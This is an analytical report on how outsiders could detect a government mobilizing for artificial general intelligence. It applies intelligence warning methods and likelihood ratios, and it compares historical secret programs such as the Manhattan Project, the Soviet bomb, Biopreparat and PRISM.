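# Leading indicators that a government is mobilizing for AGI

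## What mobilization means and what a warning sign is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Official texts of 2026 often say "super intelligence" instead. A government mobilizes for AGI when it commits authority, money and people to getting AGI built faster or under its own direction. Only buying AI products or supervising the companies that make them does not count. A government may keep its decision to mobilize secret, and outsiders would then have to infer it from side effects, such as a change in who gets chips first or a group of researchers who stop publishing. Intelligence services have worked since the late 1940s on the similar problem of telling from scattered evidence whether another state is preparing for war, and much of their method also applies to AGI.

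Private companies have led the work on AGI so far. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main physical input is compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity needed to train and run models. Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that private leadership is unusual for such an important technology, since states were deeply involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Much of the discussion of whether the state will step in goes back to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project.

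### Levels of state involvement

States can involve themselves in AI development to very different degrees. A working scale has five levels:

- **Customer.** The state buys AI services much as a company would. A tax office that pays for chatbot subscriptions is a customer.
- **Supervisor.** The state sets conditions or demands information, and the company decides what to build. The US executive order of 2023 on AI, revoked in January 2025, obliged companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to disclose the results of safety tests.
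- **Partner.** State and company pool resources for a shared goal, and the company keeps control of its own work. Boeing developed the B-47 and B-52 bombers in partnership with the US military, then used the technology for its 707 airliner.
- **Director.** The state decides what gets built and who gets the inputs, while the companies keep their owners. No US government has done this with AI. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how one might: the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law of 1950, lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of scarce supplies. A president who steered enough chips to one project would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. Whether the Act reaches that far is in dispute.
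- **Owner.** The program belongs to the state, as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, belonged to the US government.

A government starts mobilizing for AGI when it directs the work or commits to speeding it up, so only some partnerships with labs count as mobilization. If a security agency helps a lab protect its model weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy), that alone is not mobilization. If the same government pays for the lab's next data center so that AGI will arrive sooner, it has begun to mobilize, even though the lab's management stays in charge.

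A government can mobilize for AGI without nationalizing the labs. Aschenbrenner expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government. Someone who watches only for a military takeover of a lab could miss this kind of mobilization.

The opposite mistake is to treat every extension of state control as mobilization, when a government can use control to slow AGI as well as to speed it up. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines a centralized project under direct government control, at the far end of the scale, yet much of its design is meant to slow or stop development. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board with binding legal authority could refuse permission to train a new model. A separate team would develop ways to verify international limits on AI, and the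 leadership would keep open the option of giving up the race altogether. A government could take over the labs solely to use such measures. In the first weeks, its legal orders and guards might look much the same as those of a government trying to speed up AGI, and the difference would lie in how the chips were being used.

This report distinguishes three kinds of state activity: racing to build AGI, supervising or slowing its development, and buying ordinary AI services. If a dozen officials with security clearances start working at a frontier lab, their arrival alone doesn't show which kind is under way. They may be there to run a project, to test a model before release, or to install software that an intelligence agency has bought.

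### Epoch AI's "AI Manhattan Project"

The phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" has circulated in Washington since 2024, usually without a definition. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, supplied one for the research group Epoch AI. It has three features:

1. The US government initiates the project.
2. The project consolidates private-sector AI resources, such as compute.
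3. Total investment in compute reaches a share of US economic output similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak.

The third feature can be quantified. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US output, which Berg and Ho convert to about $122 billion a year today. NASA at the height of Apollo took about 0.8%, or $244 billion. They estimate that a national project with Apollo-scale funding could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. They don't predict that such a project will happen. Their estimate assumes ample funding and political support, and they leave open how secret the project would be.

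Private industry could meet the third feature without a government project, because spending of $244 billion a year is in line with a simple extrapolation of what US companies were already paying Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. An observer who saw that much money flow into American AI hardware in a year would learn almost nothing about the government's intentions. Consolidation would be a stronger sign, because competing companies have little reason to pool their compute unprompted. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's compute under one organization would give the largest project four to five times what it would otherwise have, and that this alone would bring progress in scale forward by about a year.

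Epoch AI's definition of an AI Manhattan Project is narrower than mobilization. A government that paid two rival labs to go faster but left their data centers separate would be mobilizing without meeting the definition. The definition also covers only the United States, whereas any state with the means could mobilize.

### How warning analysis works

Warning analysis grew out of the early Cold War. During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, American and British agencies began to list steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war, so that analysts would know what to look for. The standard account of the method is by Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. She wrote *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972) as a secret text for other analysts. The complete version only became public with Grabo and Goldman's *Handbook of warning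 intelligence* (2015).

Grabo distinguishes an indicator from an indication. An indicator is a step that the other side should or may take in preparation, and it belongs on a list drawn up beforehand. An indication is information that the other side is taking that step. For example, "The government places researchers under travel limits" is an indicator, and a report that a particular researcher has had to hand in a passport is an indication. Indications can be positive, negative or ambiguous. In one of Grabo's examples, Soviet troops massing on the Chinese border are a positive indication of preparation for conflict. A lack of any sign that the army is requisitioning transport is probably a negative one. An offer to negotiate at the same time is ambiguous, because it may be sincere or a way to gain time.

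Grabo's account starts from what a state preparing for war would do. Later training material adds the question of what else could produce the same observation. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a course by a firm that teaches intelligence analysts, defines an indicator of an event as a set of observable facts that would be very unlikely to occur together without that event. Hiring people who understand AI meets Grabo's definition, because a government mobilizing for AGI will almost certainly do it, but it doesn't meet the course's definition, because governments with no such plan do it too.

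A sign's baseline is how often it appears in ordinary times. Grabo gives the example of an army issuing new cards to its reservists, which may mean that a call-up is coming, but may also mean routine refresher training or a change in paperwork. An analyst needs to know how often the army reissues cards in a quiet year to judge how unusual it is this year. The same goes for the legal powers that a government might use for AGI. Berg and Ho note that the US government invoked the Defense Production Act (DPA) more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, so one more invocation, with nothing else known about it, is weak evidence that the government is mobilizing for AGI.

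An invented example shows the arithmetic. In a neighborhood of 1,000 households, 20 will move out this month. Cardboard boxes pile up outside 18 of those 20 homes, but also outside 196 of the 980 homes whose residents are staying, because people order things online. A sign reserving the curb for a moving van appears outside 10 of the 20 homes and only 5 of the 980.

| What a neighbor sees | Homes moving (of 20) | Homes staying (of 980) | Ratio of the two rates | Share of homes with the sign that are moving |
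|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes outside | 18 (90%) | 196 (20%) | 4.5 | 18 of 214, about 8% |
| Curb reserved for a van | 10 (50%) | 5 (0.5%) | about 98 | 10 of 15, about 67% |

Boxes accompany nearly every move, and they are still the poorer sign. A neighbor who sees them should go on thinking that a move is unlikely. The reserved curb misses half of all moves, yet when it does appear a move is the best explanation. What a sign is worth depends on the gap between its frequency with the event and its frequency without it, which the likelihood ratio expresses:

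likelihood ratio = P(sign, if mobilization is under way) ÷ P(sign, if it is not)

A ratio of 1 means that the sign carries no information, however dramatic it looks. A ratio below 1 marks a counter-indicator, an event that is less likely if mobilization is under way. The absence of a sign also has a ratio. Boxes are missing from the doorsteps of 10% of the homes whose residents are moving and 80% of the others, so their absence is decent evidence that the residents are staying (a ratio of one eighth). The absence of a curb reservation hardly counts as evidence, with a ratio of about one half. Signs that come in groups often share a cause, so combining their ratios takes more care than simply multiplying them.

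For AGI, the hard part is estimating how likely an event would be if the government were not mobilizing, because that estimate has to cover every other reason for the event, including supervision, ordinary purchasing and bureaucratic habit. Pherson Associates teach a procedure that needs no exact figures. The analyst writes mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a grid and candidate indicators down the side, then rates how likely each indicator is under each scenario, from highly likely to highly unlikely. The analyst discards indicators with few "unlikely" ratings, because they point to several scenarios. If the scenarios are racing, supervising and buying, the analyst would discard a rise in a ministry's AI spending but keep an order that moves one lab's chips to a rival lab, because a government that is only buying AI has no use for such an order and one that is only supervising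 has very little.

Lead time is the interval between when a sign becomes visible and when the program is running at scale. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) separates strategic warning, which arrives early enough for leaders to take countermeasures, from tactical warning, which arrives when the attacking forces are already moving. She holds that intelligence services that deliver only tactical warning have failed. Proctor's *The Warning Renaissance* (2024) would retire both terms because analysts use them so inconsistently, but it keeps the requirement that a warning leave decision-makers enough time to decide and act. Business analysts use the same criterion. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a market-intelligence firm, scores indicators for timeliness from 1 to 5, and gives the lowest score to a sign that becomes visible less than a week before the event.

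The types of warning sign don't have fixed lead times. Warning analysts once sorted their lists into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but later gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilized and moved to the border in early May, then waited there for more than three months. Before the suppression of the Hungarian revolt in 1956, the whole sequence took a few days. Reports also arrive late, so a step that looks new may be weeks old. Grabo therefore recommends a chronology that orders events by when they happened rather than when they were reported. It should also include unexplained oddities because, while "not all anomalies lead to crises, all crises are made up of anomalies."

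Some of Grabo's cautions apply to AGI with little change. Even a major national mobilization involves only a fraction of the steps on a thorough list of indicators, and observers see only a fraction of those, so most items on any list will never be checked off. Checking off items has never produced a warning by itself. Several reports may all come from a single source, as when five outlets repeat one leak about a secret AI project, which Grabo calls false confirmation. Political signs are especially unreliable because a state needs to take few political steps before it acts and can disguise most of them. Pherson Associates add that targets learn which indicators others are tracking, and adapt.

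One of Grabo's central rules applies poorly to AGI. She held that an extraordinary build-up of military force is often the best single evidence of intent, because states do not normally pay for one unless they expect to use it. An army massed at a border has no commercial use, but data centers do, and companies build them at enormous expense without any government's encouragement. A build-up of computing power is therefore evidence of a government's intent only where business cannot explain it, as with a large cluster of chips on a guarded government site with no paying customers.

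A written list of indicators is still worth making. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) warns that analysts who follow one subject for years can miss the significance of small, successive changes, and recommends indicators to guard against this. AI policy changes this way, one memorandum or procurement rule at a time. Proctor also argues that warning requires attention to what is possible as well as what is most likely. An analyst who records only the most likely explanation of each event will nearly always label it routine, even after a program has begun.

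### Six needs and the traces they leave

Grabo's analysts built their lists from three kinds of knowledge: logic and long precedent, the doctrine of the country in question, and its conduct in recent crises. For AGI, there is little of the last two, because no state has published a doctrine for mobilizing and there is no completed case to study. A list of AGI indicators therefore has to rely on logic and on precedents from other fields. The logical reasoning starts with what an AGI program could not do without.

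Mobilization needs a decision and a chain of command to carry it out. Somebody has to be able to tell several agencies, and probably several companies, what to do. Aschenbrenner treats the lack of such a chain in private labs as one of the main reasons the state would step in.

Mobilization needs money. Berg and Ho's range of $122 billion to $244 billion a year is for a crash program to increase compute. A government could spend much less from its own budget by redirecting data centers that companies had already paid for, but this would bring it into conflict with their owners.

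The program also needs priority with suppliers, because money does not help if a factory's output is already sold. The Manhattan Project held a priority rating of AAA, which put its orders ahead of others, and Berg and Ho expect an AI project to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the same purpose.

Compute and power are the largest needs. The project Berg and Ho describe would use the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. Running them in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts.

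Secrecy comes next, because a rival that steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to develop it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a US program would involve, opens by claiming that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but the case for government help with security does not depend on it. Without that help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights, according to a RAND Corporation study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites.

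Finally, the program needs people it can trust with the secret. Aschenbrenner pictures a core team of a few hundred researchers who move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

| Need | Trace it leaves | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision and a chain of command | An order or directive, a new office, a named head with authority over several agencies | Anyone, if the government publishes the order; otherwise officials, legislators and lab executives |
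| Money | Budget requests, appropriations, large contracts, unexplained growth in secret budget lines | Legislators and their staff, auditors, contractors, readers of budget documents |
| Priority over suppliers | Government orders that suppliers must fill first, late deliveries to other customers | Chip makers, builders of power equipment, the customers who have to wait |
| Compute and power | Construction, grid connections, chip shipments, private clusters that stop serving customers | Utilities, local planners, satellite-image analysts, cloud customers |
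| Secrecy | New classification rules (legal markings of information as secret), researchers who stop publishing, closed sites | Journal editors, conference organizers, academic colleagues, former employees |
| Vetted people | Clearance applications, job advertisements that require clearance, travel limits, departures without a stated destination | Colleagues, recruiters, referees whom investigators interview, foreign hosts |

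*America's Superintelligence Project* divides its discussion of a program into objective, ownership, funding, and security and counterintelligence. Most of these fit the table, but the objective does not, because it leaves no trace of its own. A program to halt AGI would also need a decision, vetted people and considerable secrecy, and an intelligence agency that bought a large AI service for classified work would need money, cleared staff and a guarded data center. An observer has to infer the objective from the size and order of the traces and from how the state uses the compute.

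## How earlier secret programs showed themselves

Historians now know what happened inside several large programs that governments once hid, so we can compare the traces those programs left with how outsiders interpreted them at the time. Most of the cases concern weapons, and many concern the atomic bomb, because the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and Germany each made a decision about it during the Second World War and watched one another.

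### The Manhattan Project

Physicists learned of nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in the first weeks of 1939, and at first discussed it openly. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of how scientists and the press reacted, reports that it was common knowledge that year that an enormously destructive bomb had come closer. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on the physicists' letters and recollections, traces the secrecy that followed to the physicists themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried in early 1939 to get laboratories outside the dictatorships to hold back their results. The attempt failed in April, when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris insisted on publishing its estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Scientists in Britain and Germany read the paper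 and alerted their governments.

British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but American journals kept publishing on it into 1940. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design. Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor, and Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. When two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward plutonium that June, colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee, which within weeks controlled what American physicists published about fission. Many of the withheld papers, including those on the discovery of plutonium, appeared in April 1946, according to APS News (2024). American cryptographers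 accepted a voluntary review of their papers in the 1980s.

The government played almost no part in the physicists' self-censorship, though an admiral who sat in on a meeting of its uranium committee in April 1940 did suggest it. *The Manhattan Project* records that the first federal money for uranium research was $6,000 in February 1940. President Roosevelt told his science adviser to explore a bomb in October 1941, and the army's project started in August 1942. Anyone who inferred a state bomb program from the silence in the summer of 1940 would have been more than a year too early, because at that point it showed only that physicists thought the subject dangerous.

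In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov drew the same inference, and by then it was correct. Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, was serving in the air force but still tried to follow foreign research. *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how he noticed that articles on uranium had disappeared and concluded that other countries were secretly building a bomb. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942. The silence had another possible explanation, since the war had drawn physicists into all kinds of secret work. A wartime item in *TIME* reported that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research could be printed. The disappearance of fission research stood out because, in Fermi's view three years earlier, every nuclear physics laboratory was working on the subject, but it took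 a specialist to notice. Yet *TIME* also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, so ordinary readers could learn that the work was secret, though not why.

Flerov's inference was right, but his letter may have changed nothing. Popular accounts give it a large effect, and in Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) Stalin promptly sets up a bomb program in response, but the evidence for this is thin. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb doubts that the letter would have made a difference by itself. Holloway says in the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a spy had already sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible.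 The report arrived in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote, and nobody acted on it. The German army was advancing on the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the material from his British agents was too good. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after news of German work had arrived by another route.

The Manhattan Project's funding was better hidden than its physics. At first officials paid for the work with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as funding the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 the project needed more than they could get that way. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024), the reporter Catie Edmondson describes how $800 million went into that year's military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Officials briefed three House leaders, including Speaker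 Sam Rayburn, and then four senators. They asked the leaders to hide the money and discourage debate. Edmondson searched the floor debate records and found no one who questioned the item. She says that she would have overlooked the phrase too, though she reads spending bills for a living.

The few legislators who grew suspicious did so for other reasons. Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan who toured military sites at his own expense looking for waste, was not allowed to visit Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and nobody would tell him why. He kept asking until the White House approved a visit. Harry Truman, who ran a Senate inquiry into war spending, also had questions, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to drop them, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Like Engel and Truman, an observer who is refused a visit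 or an answer about money can tell that a secret program exists, but can tell very little about its purpose.

Suppliers saw other signs. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, secured it a AAA priority rating, which officials otherwise kept for emergencies. Copper was so scarce that the project also borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its electromagnets. Manufacturers and officials of competing war programs could see that someone with great authority wanted unusual things quickly. But many orders in 1942 were urgent and secret, and there is no well-known case of an outsider working out from these signs that the army was building an atomic bomb. A comparable order in peacetime would stand out far more.

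The Manhattan Project leaked throughout. From September 1943, security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information and took corrective action in more than 1,200, according to the declassified official history cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most were careless rather than deliberate. Protestant ministers in the South, for example, preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. A 1944 newspaper article, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Media Censorship*, named Los Alamos, identified J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge and hinted at explosives. Even so, neither Germany nor Japan knew of the project until August 1945, according to *CIC Detachment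 Activates for Manhattan Project* (Stewart, 2023), an army history. The Soviet Union knew a great deal because it had spies inside. Models of how long a secret will last are usually based on the number of people who could reveal it. Many people revealed parts of this one, but the fragments rarely reached anyone who was both hostile and able to interpret them.

### China's first nuclear test

On September 29, 1964, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might explode its first nuclear device "in the near future". China did so on October 16. The Harvard Crimson (1964) reported the next day that the test had surprised few experts, and Johnson (1964) said in *Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device* that it had not surprised his government.

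The forecast of the Chinese nuclear test was less certain than this suggests. American agencies had followed the Chinese program for several years, but their sources were poor (Burr, 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). Overhead photographs from early August 1964 convinced analysts that a site at Lop Nor in western China was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. Their August 26 estimate nevertheless put the test after the end of the year, because they believed China would not have enough fissile material before then (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964). The analysts had let a calculation about a scarce input override photographs that indicated nearly the right date. They had been looking for plutonium, but the Chinese bomb used enriched uranium. A week before the test, officials still did not know when to expect it,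 according to Sueiro Bal, an archivist at New York Public Radio.

Rusk's announcement succeeded as a short-term warning, giving 17 days' notice of a test. The program was already years old, so the announcement was not early notice of a decision to build a bomb.

### The Soviet bomb

American intelligence learned within months that the Soviet Union was assembling an atomic program, but then badly misjudged its speed. The first sign was the movement of people. In June 1945 British intelligence reported that Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German program, had left for the Soviet Union with six colleagues. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the case at the CIA, recalls in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967) that by the end of 1945 it was clear that well over a hundred German technicians were being grouped for atomic work around a few good scientists. Intercepted letters home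 revealed where they were. Soviet censors removed anything technical, but the writers complained about the weather, and British analysts compared their remarks with weather charts until only one stretch of the Ural Mountains fitted.

Calcium production in the Soviet zone of Germany should have changed the estimate. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld volunteered in Berlin that the plant had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (Lowenhaupt) quotes the tip, in which the engineer guessed wrongly at how the calcium was used. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody had another use for so much calcium that pure. By January 1947 Bitterfeld was shipping 30 tons a month, enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while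 the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. In July three rail cars of it left for Riehl's plant near Moscow, and the CIA obtained the shipping papers.

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb program partly because it trusted prewar geological surveys, which indicated that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore to support one. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals, and they found large ones in eastern Germany in 1946. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, and so made too little allowance for espionage or for the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Even signs of high-level attention could be taken for weakness. The CIA director's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) noted that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed "the highest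 Soviet authority" in 1947. It gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible one.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Steury finds that a report issued five days earlier repeated the estimate of 1953 for the first Soviet bomb. On September 3, an air force plane picked up radioactive dust from the test over the northern Pacific. This was the 112th alert from a new detection system, and natural events had caused the previous 111. Burr (2009), writing for the National Security Archive, a research institute, finds the 1953 date repeated in a paper of September 20, after other parts of the government had detected the test.

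People outside government did little better. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* relates that some physicists publicly estimated in 1946 that the Soviets would need about five years to build a bomb, which was closer than the CIA's most probable date. Groves had said 20 years, and Truman "never", according to War on the Rocks. One early report in *TIME* said Stalin had ordered that a bomb be built within two years. The general idea was right, since Stalin had made the bomb a crash program after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, by Holloway's figures. But *TIME* named the wrong man as head of the program and added a rumor about rays that could explode atom bombs from 12 miles away, so readers had little reason to believe the part that was true.

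The absence of published papers had served Flerov well, but it was little help to the Americans. The CIA's analysts, many of them physicists, had first hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers. Open discussion of atomic research in the Soviet Union had ended with the war, however, and by March 1948 CIA field officers reported that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out. Flerov could learn from missing American papers because American physicists normally published, but silence in one field reveals little when a state hides nearly everything.

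### Programs inside civilian organizations

Atomic programs needed mines, reactors and test sites. Two later programs were harder to detect because they worked inside civilian organizations that had legitimate purposes of their own.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and soon afterwards expanded its work on them. Much of the expansion took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. Western agencies suspected a violation but did not know its scale. One striking piece of evidence was an anthrax outbreak in April 1979 in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military biological facility. It killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The US government publicly raised the possibility of a weapons accident in 1980, but some American scientists who investigated found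 the Soviet explanation plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock.

The argument lasted until insiders spoke. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a program far larger than Western governments had thought. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In 1994 American and Russian researchers showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day. That evidence had existed since 1979, but outsiders could not collect it while the city was closed to them. The large program had stayed mostly hidden for some 15 years because fermenters, freezers and trained microbiologists also serve ordinary medicine.

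PRISM is the nearest precedent for a secret arrangement between a government and frontier labs. Through it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic surveillance, collected emails and other data of foreign targets from American internet companies. Microsoft joined first, in September 2007. Yahoo, Google, Facebook and others followed, and Apple joined in October 2012. The public learned of the program in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave to journalists. By then, nine well-known internet services were taking part.

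Outsiders could have seen the legal authority, because Congress debated and passed it in public. Laws of 2007 and 2008 allowed the government to compel communications companies to help it watch foreigners abroad. In January 2009 a secret court published an opinion showing that an unnamed company, now known to be Yahoo, had challenged such an order and lost. A careful reader could have concluded that the government was using its new power on at least one reluctant firm, but could not have known which other firms were involved or how much data they handed over. The rest of the program left few traces because it cost only about $20 million a year, ran on equipment the companies already had, and involved small teams who were forbidden to talk about it.

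PRISM shows that large technology companies with thousands of inquisitive employees can keep a relationship with the government secret for more than five years. It was not a mobilization of industry, since the state only took data from the companies and they kept control of their products. A government that wanted only an early copy of each frontier model could probably keep that secret too. If it wanted most of a lab's chips and researchers, far more employees and customers would notice.

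### False alarms

The Allies based their belief in an advanced German bomb on real observations. Albert Einstein's second letter meant for Roosevelt, reprinted in *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012), reported that interest in uranium had intensified in Germany since the outbreak of war. Einstein had already pointed out that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was working with uranium chemists at one of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes, the country's leading research centers. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that the German army took charge of one of those institutes and used the draft to bring in Otto Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists.

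The Allies mistook German nuclear research for mobilization. Germany decided during the war not to build a bomb. Holloway cites an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the German project, and says that when the armaments minister asked Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. In 1944, American officials still feared that Germany was moving faster than they were, and they used that fear to justify asking Congress for money. Late that year, a US mission following the Allied armies finally found papers in Strasbourg showing how little Germany had done.

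Steury still exaggerates Germany's progress, writing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. Lowenhaupt more credibly writes that the Germans were just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor. The Americans had passed that point in December 1942 and still needed two and a half years to make a bomb. Germany also had nothing like the plant the United States had to build at Oak Ridge, with housing for about 75,000 workers. Allied leaders should have given that absence more weight than the presence of famous physicists, although they had reason to be cautious when a mistake could lose them the war.

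In both atomic cases, analysts filled gaps in the evidence with their own side's experience. The Allies thought the Germans were ahead because they knew what they themselves would do with Heisenberg's talents, and the CIA thought the Soviets were behind because it knew how long the American project had taken with excellent ore. A Western analyst could repeat either mistake by assuming that China must organize an AGI program as the United States would, or that a shortage of advanced chips must hold it back.

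The other famous false alarm came from a checklist. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, launched Operation RYaN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad were to watch for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later published the instructions. Officers were to look for blood drives and report the price paid to donors; whoever wrote the list apparently did not know that British donors are unpaid. They were also to count the lit windows and parked cars at government ministries at night, and to watch for the mass slaughter of cattle.

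Each item made some sense alone, since a state about to fight a nuclear war might keep its officials late and stock up on blood, but ministries also work late over budgets and hospitals run blood drives every year. The KGB had little idea how often these things happened in normal times, and the list gave officers few ways to report that nothing was wrong. According to Gordievsky, many officers did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming details because Moscow had demanded them. Moscow then treated the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

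The fear peaked around November 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons and some Soviet forces went on alert. A board that advises the US president on intelligence concluded in 1990 that the Soviet fear had been genuine and that American agencies had been slow to take it seriously. Some historians doubt that Moscow was close to acting on it. Either way, the list of indicators had frightened its users further without informing them better. A government that uses a similar list to track a rival's AGI effort, and rewards only reports that confirm the effort exists, could persuade itself that it needs to race.

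### Which kinds of sign worked

| Kind of sign | Where it appeared | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists stop publishing | American fission research, 1940–42 | Flerov read it correctly in 1942; in 1940 it would have misled him. Of little use against the Soviet Union, where silence was normal |
| Known specialists move | German physicists in 1939 and after 1945 | Revealed both programs early; led the Allies to overrate the German one |
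| Unusual material in large amounts | Bitterfeld calcium, 1946–47 | Pointed to large-scale uranium production more than two years before the test; analysts discounted it |
| Specialized construction | Lop Nor, 1964 | Gave nearly the right date for the test |
| Estimated shortage of an input | Soviet uranium; Chinese fissile material | Wrong both times, and overrode better evidence |
| Budget lines | US military spending bill, 1944 | Almost no one outside the secret noticed |
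| Priority orders | Manhattan Project | Visible to suppliers, but lost among other urgent war orders |
| Refused access | Oak Ridge | Showed that there was a secret, not what it was |
| Leaks and rumors | Manhattan Project; early reports on Stalin's bomb | Often true, rarely usable without other evidence |
| Published legal powers | PRISM | Showed what the state could do, not how far it went |
| Accidents | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Strong evidence, disputed for more than a decade |
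| Insiders who talk | British report of 1941; Pasechnik; Snowden | The most detailed source; Moscow distrusted the first, and the other two came years into the program |
| Everyday activity with no baseline | Operation RYaN | Produced a false alarm |

These cases are a biased sample. Secret programs enter the historical record when somebody exposes them, when they end in something conspicuous, such as a nuclear explosion, or when a government opens its files. A program that stayed hidden and was quietly closed would not be in the table, so the table probably makes secrecy look harder than it is. People also tend to retell inferences that proved right, such as Flerov's, and nobody has counted the scientists who noticed a gap in some other journal, suspected a weapon and were wrong. Without counts of false alarms, we can't estimate the likelihood ratio of a publication silence or of most other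 signs in the table. The air force's 111 natural alerts are a rare case in which somebody recorded the false alarms as well as the success.

The sample is also narrow. Nearly all of it comes from a world war or the Cold War. The clearest physical signs came from bomb programs, which, unlike AGI, need materials and sites with few civilian uses. Biopreparat and PRISM are closer models in that respect than the Manhattan Project, and outsiders learned the scale of both mainly from former insiders.

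## Offices, presidential orders and budgets

Unlike the secret decisions that began the wartime bomb programs, many of the US government's decisions about AI in 2026 were public: two executive orders, a national security memorandum, a Pentagon strategy, an accord with industry and a task force with "Super Intelligence" in its name. It is harder to tell which of them commit the government to anything.

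### Telling words from commitments

An official act is a commitment to the extent that somebody has to give something up for it. An appropriation takes money from other uses, and an office with real power takes that power from existing offices, which usually resist. Speeches and name changes require giving up almost nothing, so a government will produce them whether or not it is mobilizing. They are therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

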